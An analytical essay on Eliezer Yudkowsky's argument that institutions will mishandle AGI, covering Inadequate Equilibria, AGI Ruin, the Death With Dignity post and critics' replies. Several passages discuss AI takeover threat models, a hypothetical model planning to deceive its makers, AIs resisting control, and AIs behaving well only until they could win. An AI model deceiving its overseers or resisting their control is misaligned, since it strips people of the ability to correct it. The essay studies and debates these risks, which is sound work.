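# Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that civilization will not respond competently to AGI

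## The 2017 theory of why institutions fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and decision theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He is concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses the best humans in every kind of intellectual work, and he thinks a superintelligence would by default kill everyone. Alignment is the task of preventing this by getting a powerful AI to pursue goals that are safe for people.

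Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on two logically independent claims. The first is that alignment is very hard. The second is that governments, companies and universities will mishandle the arrival of AGI, failing to take even cheap and obvious precautions, and he argues that this failure is already visible. An incompetent civilization might survive if alignment turned out to be easy, but the harder alignment is, the more competence matters.

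In 2022 Yudkowsky said that the present world does not look like one that survives. His reasoning about institutions is older and mostly concerns hospitals, central banks and scientific journals. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) set out to explain how a society full of intelligent people can fail for years to make an obvious improvement, and when an outsider can fairly conclude that this has happened.

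### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The theory starts from the idea of efficient prices in finance. A price is efficient, relative to some observer, when that observer cannot predict whether it will rise or fall on average, though it can still jump. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so nobody with only that information can expect to gain by trading. Prices of large stocks come close to this because thousands of well-paid people look for errors, and anyone who finds one makes money from a trade that also corrects it.

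Houses are different, because an investor who thinks a particular house overpriced has no way to bet against it. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices only rise, and 10,000 professional investors who expect the local industry to collapse. The professionals can decline to buy, and that is all they can do. The optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, and the price ends too high on information that anyone could look up. He calls such a market inexploitable: an outsider can see the mistake and still cannot profit by correcting it. (The error runs one way only. Any of the professionals would snap up a house that was too cheap.)

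Yudkowsky encountered a small example of this in 2016, when one betting market gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning the presidency and another gave her 80%. Fees, taxes and an $850 limit on each bet cut his expected gain from betting on the gap to about $30. The gap persisted because the same obstacles deterred everyone else too.

Adequacy concerns things people want other than money. A system is adequate at a given rate, say ten thousand lives saved for $100,000, if somebody has already made every improvement available at that rate. To show how a system can fall short, Yudkowsky builds a toy model of science in which researchers take up any project that promises two citations per day of work, and funders back any project that brings them enough prestige. A study that would save many lives but bring few citations and little prestige attracts neither group. If only the researchers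 had the wrong motive, one altruistic researcher could go to a willing funder and do the study. Because both groups want something else, an altruistic researcher can't find funding and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. The result is an inadequate equilibrium, a stable situation in which nobody makes a known improvement because nobody able to make it would gain by acting alone.

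A newcomer with a better way of serving the system's official purpose therefore tends to lose. Everyone inside is already competing as hard as they can for publications, grants or votes, and the better way wins none of those. An outsider can still make private gains. When standard lightboxes failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky hung 130 LED bulbs around their home, and her symptoms mostly went away. One patient without a control group is poor evidence about light therapy, but the case illustrates the sort of small, cheap action he thinks an outsider can sensibly try at home.

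### Three ways to get stuck

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of institutional failure into three categories, though he admits to forcing the fit somewhat. The simplest is that the people who make decisions do not personally gain or lose from the results. For example, a central banker whose policy adds a trillion dollars to the national economy gets no bonus for it.

Another cause is that people who know something cannot make others believe them. In the textbook case, the seller of a used car knows that it is sound but cannot prove it, so buyers who would pay $10,000 for a sound car offer $8,000 for one that might not be. Owners of good cars withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse, and offers fall further. Yudkowsky extends this to public alarm, arguing that so many people claim their cause is urgent that an honest claim carries almost no information.

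Yudkowsky ranks bad Nash equilibria above the other causes. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing course alone. There may be several, some worse for everybody than others. Suppose ten researchers work under an old publishing standard, and each gets a career benefit of 2. If all ten moved to a better standard, each would get 3. Anyone who moved alone would get 0, because journals and hiring committees still go by the old one. Moving together would raise the total from 20 to 30, but each researcher stays because moving alone would mean going from 2 to 0.

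Even a fair amount of trust does not help much. Suppose the new standard benefits researchers only if everyone adopts it, and a researcher thinks that each of the nine others will switch, independently, with probability *p*. Switching is worth 3*p*⁹ on average, while keeping the old standard is worth a certain 2, so switching is better only if *p* is above about 0.96. A researcher who is 90% sure of each colleague should expect about 1.16 from switching, and so should keep the old standard.

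Once reached, the better standard would hold, since a researcher who went back alone would get at most 2 instead of 3. Yudkowsky finds it galling that people fail to reach a good outcome even when it is stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating even after both have agreed to cooperate, so it is not very surprising when cooperation collapses. A known solution is a pledge that binds each researcher only if all ten sign, which makes signing safe. But the ten must trust whoever runs the pledge, and somebody has to take the trouble to organize it, and science has few customs for doing either.

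A bad equilibrium can persist even when nobody holds the original mistaken belief, because people act on what they expect others to believe. A startup needs several rounds of investment, so its first backers must guess what later backers will think. If they think later investors favour red-haired founders, they will turn down a blonde founder even if they find the preference silly. Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in elections. Voters avoid candidates they think cannot win, journalists treat policies outside the usual range as blunders, and politicians keep quiet about such policies.

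### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy Yudkowsky had called deranged in a draft. He meant that the bank was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, and Yudkowsky was not an economist. He answered that he had not worked it out himself, but had read economists' blogs, above all Scott Sumner's, and judged who was right. He also did not find the bank's error strange, because its governors gained nothing personally from growth, nobody else could change the money supply, and investors who saw the error had already priced it in.

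Less than a month after that exchange, the Bank of Japan, under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. This looked like a test, and Yudkowsky reports that real growth of 2.3% followed immediately, whereas output had previously been trending down.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official statistics and found no decline in Japan's output before 2013 apart from the Great Recession. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change of trend after Kuroda arrived, and inflation did not settle at the central bank's 2% target in the years that followed. Hausman and Wieland (2015) had already reported that the new policy weakened the yen and raised share prices in 2014, but that its effects outside financial markets were muted. They put growth at 0.9% a year from late 2012 to mid-2015. Government spending also accounted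 for a measurable part of the growth in 2013, according to *Some Observations on the Efficacy of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, a post on the blog Econbrowser.

Barnett does not say that printing more money was a mistake. A defender of Yudkowsky can also argue that Japan never carried out the policy in full, since inflation stayed under target. That may well be right as economics, but it would mean the policy was never properly tested, and Yudkowsky offered 2013 as a rare case in which events had tested an outsider's criticism of a government. His argument from incentives, that a central bank can go on being wrong for a long time without anyone profiting from the correction, is unaffected. But the example no longer shows that an amateur spotted a trillion-dollar error and then saw it confirmed. Yudkowsky also got the growth figures wrong while claiming to have been proved right, which is rather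 close to what the friend was worried about.

### Fish oil for infants

The longest case concerns newborns who cannot digest food and whom hospitals feed through a vein. The usual American mixture took its fat from soybean oil, and Yudkowsky argues that this deprived infants of fats found in breast milk, damaging their livers and brains and killing some of them. A fish-oil product called Omegaven was already on sale in Europe. By his account, only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could supply a correct formula in 2012, and in 2016 doctors elsewhere still had to request a special permit for a baby whose liver was already failing.

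Yudkowsky uses a dialogue to explain why nobody fixed the problem. A visitor from a saner planet keeps asking why, and an economist keeps adding reasons, none of which depends on anyone being malicious. Nobody ran a large trial because journals and universities reward discovery over confirmation. A doctor who used an unapproved product risked dismissal, and a hospital that allowed it risked a lawsuit. The chemistry was too obscure to stir up public anger.

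On 27 July 2018, eight months after the book came out, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven for infants with this liver disease, as the hospital Texas Children's (2018) reported. The fullest account of the delay is Scott Alexander's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, which relies mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to get the product approved. In 2002 the FDA took 48 hours to let her hospital import Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy. Leftover Omegaven then prevented the liver disease in laboratory animals, but when Gura's team sent out almost twenty grant proposals, funders replied each time that the fats could not be the cause. In 2004, while the team still lacked money for more animal studies, the first infant with liver disease received Omegaven and recovered. In 2006 the FDA funded a small randomized trial, in which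 deaths fell by a factor of four. Other hospitals wanted more evidence, but Gura's hospital was convinced enough to refuse a larger trial, because some babies would have had to stay on the old mixture. The manufacturer, Fresenius, did not expect to make money from a rare disease and applied for approval only in 2012, after Gura's group had campaigned in the press.

Much of this fits the theory well. Funders, journals and the manufacturer each had an understandable reason to do nothing, and the impasse over the trial is as clear a trap as any in the dialogue. Other parts fit badly. The regulator was one of Gura's few allies, although Alexander still blames the cost of the approval process for deterring everyone else. Boston was also not the only place offering the treatment. Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reports that nearly 300 infants were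 treated at Texas Children's over the previous decade. The science was less settled than the dialogue suggests. Alexander cites a review of the trials that found a single weak study on the main point, and he withdrew his earlier statement that infants needed the fish oil for their development, since the problem was a specific liver disease.

Yudkowsky also drew a much larger conclusion from the case: since the babies were still dying, there must be literally nobody on Earth who understood the problem, could start a project, tried to do the most good possible and thought this the best use of their life. It is debatable whether Gura's colleagues fit that whole description, but they had been working on the problem for thirteen years, and their campaign had brought an application to the FDA five years before the book appeared. The system was horribly slow but not stuck. Applying the theory to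 AGI therefore requires a further premise, that a correction arriving fourteen years late would be worth nothing.

### Against modesty, and against cynicism

The theory conflicts with what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely trust one's own judgment over that of experts or the majority. The software developer Hal Finney held a strong form of this view and took the average opinion of humanity as his default on most questions. Others cite the Dunning-Kruger studies to argue that feeling competent is weak evidence of being competent. In those studies, people who scored in the bottom half of a test believed they had beaten about 60% of the others, and people in the top half guessed about 70%. There is also an argument from symmetry that if your disagreement with me shows that your standards are poor, then my disagreement with you shows that mine are poor too.

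Yudkowsky objects that this reasoning gives the same advice whatever the institution is like. He defers completely to the stock market because it pays people to correct its errors, and a central bank's committee has no such arrangement. He adds that picking the right side in a dispute between experts is far easier than becoming an expert, just as picking the winner among four runners is easier than running fifty kilometres. That is true, but the Japanese example suggests that one also has to know what the chosen expert's view implies and whether it has come true.

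Yudkowsky's own experiences with doctors were mixed. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke when she was having a migraine, and the emergency room staff were right not to hurry. Another time, a dermatologist unsuccessfully treated his dandruff as eczema, and years later an antifungal shampoo he had found online cleared it up. He concludes that he should check each time whether the doctors are right.

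Yudkowsky warns just as firmly against the opposite error, excessive cynicism. He concedes that anyone with slightly relaxed standards can argue that almost any institution is broken. He tests such arguments by checking what else they imply. If the infant deaths happened because parents do not really care about their babies, few parents should have gone to extraordinary lengths, but some drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven in Boston. A given failure needs only so much dysfunction to explain it, and every proposed dysfunction competes with the rest. "Sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong," he writes. The same standard applies to his later argument about AGI. Politicians' bad incentives are not enough to show that they will fail over AGI; somebody has to show the failure, and then show that bad incentives explain it better than the alternatives do.

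### One obstinate person

In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the book "a little gem" but questioned how often equilibria are needed to explain institutional failure. In about two thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he traced the problem to a single person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Aaronson did not think that he, his friends or his colleagues would have been as obstinate in the same position. If he is right, a lack of incentive does not explain the refusals, because others with the same incentives would have helped.

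Douglas Knight, commenting on the review, answered that Yudkowsky is writing about a different kind of system. The book's question is whether an outsider may hold an opinion that the experts lack, and the obstacles there are mostly informational. Knight added that the Bank of Japan was an extreme case of a tendency common to central banks, which one person's temperament could hardly explain, and that Congress dictates much of what the FDA does.

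The two thirds is one academic's recollection of quarrels that were presumably small enough for one official to settle, so it would be rash to apply the fraction to central banks or AI policy. The distinction between an obstinate official and a bad equilibrium still matters, because a government can solve only the first problem by replacing someone. Japan's monetary policy changed after an election brought in a prime minister who wanted the change and a governor willing to make it, which seems closer to Aaronson's account than to the example of ten researchers waiting for one another.

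Aaronson also gives some evidence for the other side. By Yudkowsky's criteria, theoretical computer science should be healthy, because it needs no expensive equipment and any outsider who solves a well-defined problem gets the credit. Yet people outside the field invented Bitcoin and quantum computing. Some theoretical computer scientists founded a conference to reward simple, bold ideas over technical display, but it came to closely resemble the field's other conferences.

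### How much of the book is about AI

Very little of the theory rests on AI. None of the nine online instalments of *Inadequate Equilibria* mentions AI in its title, and the chapters that set out the theory use it mostly as an illustration. Yudkowsky recalls the years before 2015, when hardly anyone worked on alignment, and asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do. He compares efficient prices to a superintelligence's estimate of the number of atoms in the Sun, because a layman cannot predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. He argues that MIRI has a chance of doing better than universities because its private donors free it from competing for publications, and he complains that listeners took this as a boast about status.

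The passage closest to the later argument is an aside about what respectable people can say. Yudkowsky writes that Elon Musk's offhand remark about "summoning the demon" broke the silence around AGI, and that Stephen Hawking's careful 2014 essay did not. As late as 2017, he often heard from AI researchers who were worried about safety but did not dare to say so openly, a problem he also discussed that year in an essay on why there would be no fire alarm for AGI. This kind of silence fits his third cause, since each person keeps quiet because the others do. It can also end quickly, as he thinks it did in American politics on same-sex marriage, when support had been growing for years and a few prominent people spoke up and got away with it.

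## The 2022 claim that this is not a surviving world

American hospitals got fish oil about fourteen years late, and infants born after that still benefited. To apply his theory to AGI, Yudkowsky needs a reason why a late correction would not help. He gave one near the beginning of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of 43 numbered points from June 2022, where he argues that people could not recover from a mistake about AGI as they do from mistakes about money or medicine. Most of the points concern the technical difficulty of alignment. In the last seven, he discusses the people working on the problem and concludes that the present world does not look like one that survives.

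Yudkowsky thinks researchers could manage alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he says they will have neither. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that could do something world-changing with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

### One try and a deadline

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everyone. Researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems because those failures do limited harm, but a bad enough mistake with an AI this capable would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Scientists and engineers usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong several times first, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from losing the chance to do that.

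The deadline comes from the spread of hardware and knowledge. The chips that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the big developers held back together, they would postpone the deadline without removing it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. Nor can a careful developer build something weak and safe and leave it at that, because somebody else will build the strong version. (In his examples this is usually Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.)

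He infers that somebody must use a powerful AGI for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is destroying all the world's AI chips. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show how much power a pivotal act would take. An AI that strong is dangerous to run, and he thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could carry one out.

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated every point that August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They mostly accepted the point about the first critical try, though one said it is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure kills everyone. They disagreed with one another about the deadline, and one thought that Western laboratories could feasibly cooperate, which might give them enough time. They objected most to the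 need for a pivotal act, because they saw no reason why a few people had to end the danger in a single act.

Yudkowsky also assumes part of what he wants to prove when he says a pivotal act is necessary, since nobody needs one if governments can stop AGI by agreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), who replied to the list within the month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that such agreements have often failed even when the stakes were plain. He still thought one was much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied. He wrote that Yudkowsky would need extreme confidence about how governments work to give up on ordinary politics, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about them to justify it.

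### Space probes and forts

Yudkowsky returned to the first critical try in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He begins with Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers could not visit it to make repairs, so they designed it to accept new software by radio, which would let them correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not send a correction and never regained contact.

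His next case is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked slowly through a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky also describes the Maginot Line, the French forts begun in 1929. French planners expected a German force to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops. The Germans got through quickly, and France had no chance to rebuild the line and try again.

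Yudkowsky argues that a war can be a single try even though an army can lose some battles and learn from them. He gives the same answer to people who propose to practise on smaller AIs. Any experiment that people are sure to survive involves an AI that cannot kill them, and an AI may behave differently once it can, so good behaviour in the experiment does not show that a more powerful AI can be trusted.

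Viking 1 is an odd example for Yudkowsky's case, because it shows that careful people sometimes succeed on the first try. It was NASA's first Mars lander, and it worked for six years. His explanation is that good engineers only take on projects that should work according to established science. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, however good NASA's procedures are. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems even less well than biologists understand ageing, and that they should refuse too. The incompetence he alleges is therefore mainly poor judgment about what to attempt, which better testing would not fix.

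### What surviving worlds have

In point 37 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that in most fields, young optimists run into difficulties and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. For example, the scientists who proposed the first AI workshop, at Dartmouth in 1956, hoped for a significant advance in one summer because nobody had yet failed at it. AGI will produce no such veterans if the first major failure kills everyone. Yudkowsky therefore advises becoming a cynic early, because if you can predict that you will be more pessimistic later, you should be more pessimistic now.

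He then applies the 2017 toy model of science to AI safety. Researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Recruiting famous geniuses at $5 million each would not help much either, because they made their names in fields where it is easy to see who is right. He also treats the list itself as evidence, because after twenty-one years he still had to write it himself, although he was in poor health and had tried hard to find a replacement.

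Yudkowsky writes that surviving worlds had a plan decades ago: "It is a written plan. The plan is not secret." In this world, he says, most organizations have no plan, and he can immediately see what is wrong with every plan on offer. In a surviving world, people in charge would look for flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to somebody else, and half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment. Anyone who pointed out a problem that could kill everyone on Earth would get either a solution or a reason why it would not happen, rather than the shrug they get in this world. He adds that many of those better worlds die anyway because the problem is hard.

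### The inference in numbers

Yudkowsky attaches no figures to this argument, but it has the form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of survival after seeing a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign in surviving worlds ÷ chance of the sign in doomed worlds)

Made-up numbers can show how the absence of a plan affects the estimated chance of survival. If the odds start even, and 5% of surviving worlds lack a plan at this stage compared with 50% of doomed ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds then fall from 1:1 to 1:10, and the chance of survival falls from 50% to about 9%. If 25% of surviving worlds lack a plan instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 33%. If surviving worlds lack plans as often as doomed ones do, the chance stays at 50%.

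Nobody has observed any of these frequencies, because we have only one world to observe and its outcome is still unknown. Yudkowsky bases his description of surviving worlds on his judgment of what solving a hard problem requires. That judgment may be good, but it cannot establish whether the true figure is 5% or 25%.

The lack of a plan, the single author and the unproductive field probably should not be counted as separate evidence. Very few people worked on alignment in 2022, and a tiny field will tend to have few authors and few plans whatever its eventual fate. If its size explains all three signs, somebody who has seen one should expect the other two. Suppose each sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Starting from even odds, the first sign lowers the chance of survival to about 9%, and the other two barely change it. Multiplying all three ratios would give odds of 1:1,000, or a 0.1%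 chance, but that is correct only if the signs are independent once the outcome is fixed.

If the absence of a plan is evidence against survival, the same rule makes the presence of one evidence for it, which is less comfortable for Yudkowsky. In the first set of numbers, 95% of surviving worlds and 50% of doomed ones have a plan, so seeing one should raise the chance of survival from 50% to about 66%.

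### Plans and authors

Christiano is a useful critic because he shares much of the pessimism about institutions. He thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and he lowered that estimate because of the COVID pandemic. He grants that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that a clearer plan would help.

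But Christiano doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, and sees no reason to defer to him about what successful plans look like. The DeepMind alignment team also listed this point among those it disagreed with most, because it did not think a world needed such a plan to survive. Both replies would raise the 5% in the arithmetic above. Neither lists hard projects that succeeded without a plan, and Christiano admits that he states most of his disagreements without argument. So the disagreement over the most important likelihood is between one expert's hunch and those of several others.

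The critics have more evidence on who could have written the list. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky mainly collected points that other people had already made, and that colleagues had better things to do than write such a list. He cites a report by the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's twenty or so technical ones, and about half of them are not on Yudkowsky's list. A researcher commenting under Christiano's post also objected to the idea that only people who discovered the problem themselves can make progress on it, arguing that nobody demands this of people who work on climate change.

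The same commenter mentioned having privately written out disagreements with the list when it appeared. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and asked whether people were waiting for Christiano to speak before they dared to. The question is fair and fits his 2017 account of how silence sustains itself. But the exchange does not support his claim that nobody else could do the thinking, since this researcher had done some and kept it private.

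### How much small failures teach

Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it, since researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures. He thinks the real difficulty is that companies can build and sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

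Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and in 2026 he complained bitterly that critics kept attributing the opposite view to him. A commenter under *Irretrievability* pointed out that this leaves a disagreement about how much of what people learn from safe systems will carry over to dangerous ones. People cannot work out that amount from stories about space probes. Another commenter compared the dispute to one where everyone agrees that painters make money by selling pictures, but not on whether some painters will sell enough to cover the rent.

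*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post from April of that year, offers the hopeful answer that developers only need methods that carry over from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, rather than across several generations, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. Companies already used AI heavily in their own research, and the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky feared had not come. One of his defenders replied that it was too early to expect the jump, because models could not yet work on their own for long without going in circles. The defender also said that proceeding in small steps means relying on an opponent not to do anything drastic before you have updated your defences.

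Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) found no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow smoothly, each generation could help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime", however small the last step may be. Their answer establishes that some step is the dangerous one, but not that methods which survived all the earlier steps will fail at it.

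Kraus also objected that the authors assume society will fail to notice or act on the dangers of AI. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. By late 2026 the leading companies did test their models for dangerous behaviour and some governments had passed AI laws, so Kraus was right that society would do something, though this doesn't show that the tests and laws are any good.

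His objection also shows a weakness in the surviving-world test, which is based on how the world looked in 2022. Lost jobs, scams or an attack could alarm the public long before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus thought would need its own book.

### What could count against the case

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, who had caught Yudkowsky's error about Japan, made a broader criticism with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they are not neutral. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions only about a future superintelligence, and none that can be checked on earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting, they said, yet Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation as something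 their theory had allowed for. The critics also expected a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, could resist control in some situations but could not take over the world.

A defender of Yudkowsky can say that an AI with no chance of winning has no reason to start a fight, so both sides should expect today's AIs to behave well. That reply is sound, but it means that good behaviour cannot settle the dispute, and Yudkowsky has to find his evidence elsewhere.

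Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against physicists over the Higgs boson and expected AGI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The second forecast matters for institutions because a government can find and regulate a few huge companies more easily than a hidden team. In Yudkowsky's favor, a commenter under the 2026 re-evaluation recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with him about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also said that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the slow economic take-off he used to expect.

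The charge is weaker against the claim about institutions, because Yudkowsky described what a surviving world would look like and anyone can check whether the things he described exist.

### The same signs in 2026

Laboratories now publish plans of a sort. Vika (2022), of DeepMind's alignment team, collected the team's work in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* five months after Yudkowsky's list came out. One post that links to *AGI Ruin*, from March 2023, is a critique of OpenAI's plan to have AI research assistants help with alignment. A critic commenting on the re-evaluation summarized Anthropic's plan as trying every method it has and hoping that this is enough once a model can begin to improve itself. The critic added that Anthropic's own reports showed the company becoming less sure that its models were aligned.

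These plans are written and public, which is part of what Yudkowsky asked for. They fall far short of the rest of his standard, which is that he should not be able to see gaping holes in them. In 2026 he wrote that nobody wise would try to make a superintelligence with anything like modern methods. On that view, every plan to build one soon fails before he reads it. The failure therefore reflects his opinion of alignment and is very little evidence of how competently the laboratories plan. Somebody who already thinks alignment is very hard should not lower the odds again because the plans fail a test based on that same belief.

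His complaint about being the only author has held up worst. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. One commenter on the re-evaluation thought that the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes were now arguing the technical details better than MIRI was, and that the work of persuading experts the risk is real was almost done. Still, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* used Yudkowsky's list as the baseline when it surveyed the field's progress in March 2026. It credits the field with a good deal of progress over the previous four or five years as it grew, whereas Yudkowsky had expected more money to produce mostly noise. The field has not drawn in half of the string theorists, and no laboratory can now meet his requirement that the plan should have existed several decades before 2022.

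## What Yudkowsky has said should be done

Yudkowsky thinks a plan should have existed decades ago. He gave his advice on what to do now in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 1 April 2022, two months before the list. He assumes that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. He advises people to improve the odds of survival anyway, and to take satisfaction in the improvement because survival itself is unlikely.

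In Yudkowsky's hypothetical scenario, the failure is mostly institutional. A DeepMind researcher examines the inner workings of a new model and finds signs that it may be planning to deceive its makers. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a model that wouldn't do this. The company carries on because the evidence is uncertain and rival projects are close behind. Yudkowsky still thinks the warning was worth having, because he believes humanity dies with a little more dignity if somebody at least looked for signs of danger.

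### Dignity in bits

He defines dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and with logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit:

dignity gained = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)

A project that raises the chance of survival from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024 almost exactly doubles the odds, from 1:1,023 to 1:511, so it counts as about one bit. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 67% takes the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1 and also counts as about one bit, though its increase in probability is about 170 times as large.

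Yudkowsky chose this scale partly for morale. When survival looks very unlikely, doubling the chance takes it "from 0% to 0%", and people find it hard to work for that. But ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise the chance from 1 in 1,024 to about a half, and on the log scale the first project counts as much as the last.

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked its wording, but he liked the scale because it lets optimists and pessimists agree on how much work is worth. He imagined a research breakthrough that cut his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Measured in probability, the breakthrough looks ten times as valuable to Christiano as to Yudkowsky, but measured in bits, it is worth about 1.2 to Christiano and 1.0 to Yudkowsky.

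Treating log odds as the literal goal, though, can mean turning down good gambles. One commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better because it averages 0.55%, but its average log odds equal those of a flat 0.32% chance, so anyone maximizing average log odds would refuse it. Yudkowsky replied that people should aim to maximize the probability itself in the long term. Log odds are a short-term guide for someone who expects many more chances to improve things, much as a gambler with many bets to come stakes only a fraction of the bankroll on each.

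### What the rule forbids

Giving up fails the test because it does not improve anyone's odds. Planning only for convenient worlds also fails. Some people assume their scheme can work because, if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky objects that they rarely stop at one such assumption. A plan that needs three independent things to be true, each with a 10% chance, fits one possible world in a thousand. He expects that if anyone survives, it will be thanks to a surprise that nobody planned on, and that only people who stayed realistic will be ready to use it.

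He also rules out desperate unethical acts, mainly because he thinks they would fail. In a field this difficult, he says, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has essentially no chance, and the people who think up such schemes tend to overlook the harm the schemes do. Lying about the odds would destroy the trust people would need if a real opportunity came. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. A commenter answered that a scheme that really improved the odds, even slightly, should go ahead whatever rules it broke. Another replied that people often misjudge whether such small effects help or hurt. That reply seems right to me about desperate people, but it makes the prohibition depend on how well people judge consequences.

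### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to work out what is true. Rob Bensinger, who ran communications at MIRI, explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed that the title and that last answer were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although the 0% was not exact. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to adopt the post's attitude. The staff did not all share Yudkowsky's estimate either. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

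Readers complained that a post announcing a strategy did not contain one. Yudkowsky had dismissed most alignment research without saying what the researchers should do instead, and some of them felt abandoned. When he was asked a similar question in 2021, his first response was "I don't know." Bensinger agreed that an attitude is not a strategy. He suggested trying new approaches to alignment, helping other scientists understand the problem, and building teams that could exploit a breakthrough.

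Others found the post demoralizing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximize the log odds, but doubted that thinking about a dignified death would help him do it. (In card games, an out is a card that could still win you the hand.) Bensinger replied that people differ and should use whatever attitude works for them. One reader said the post had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the post encouraged or discouraged.

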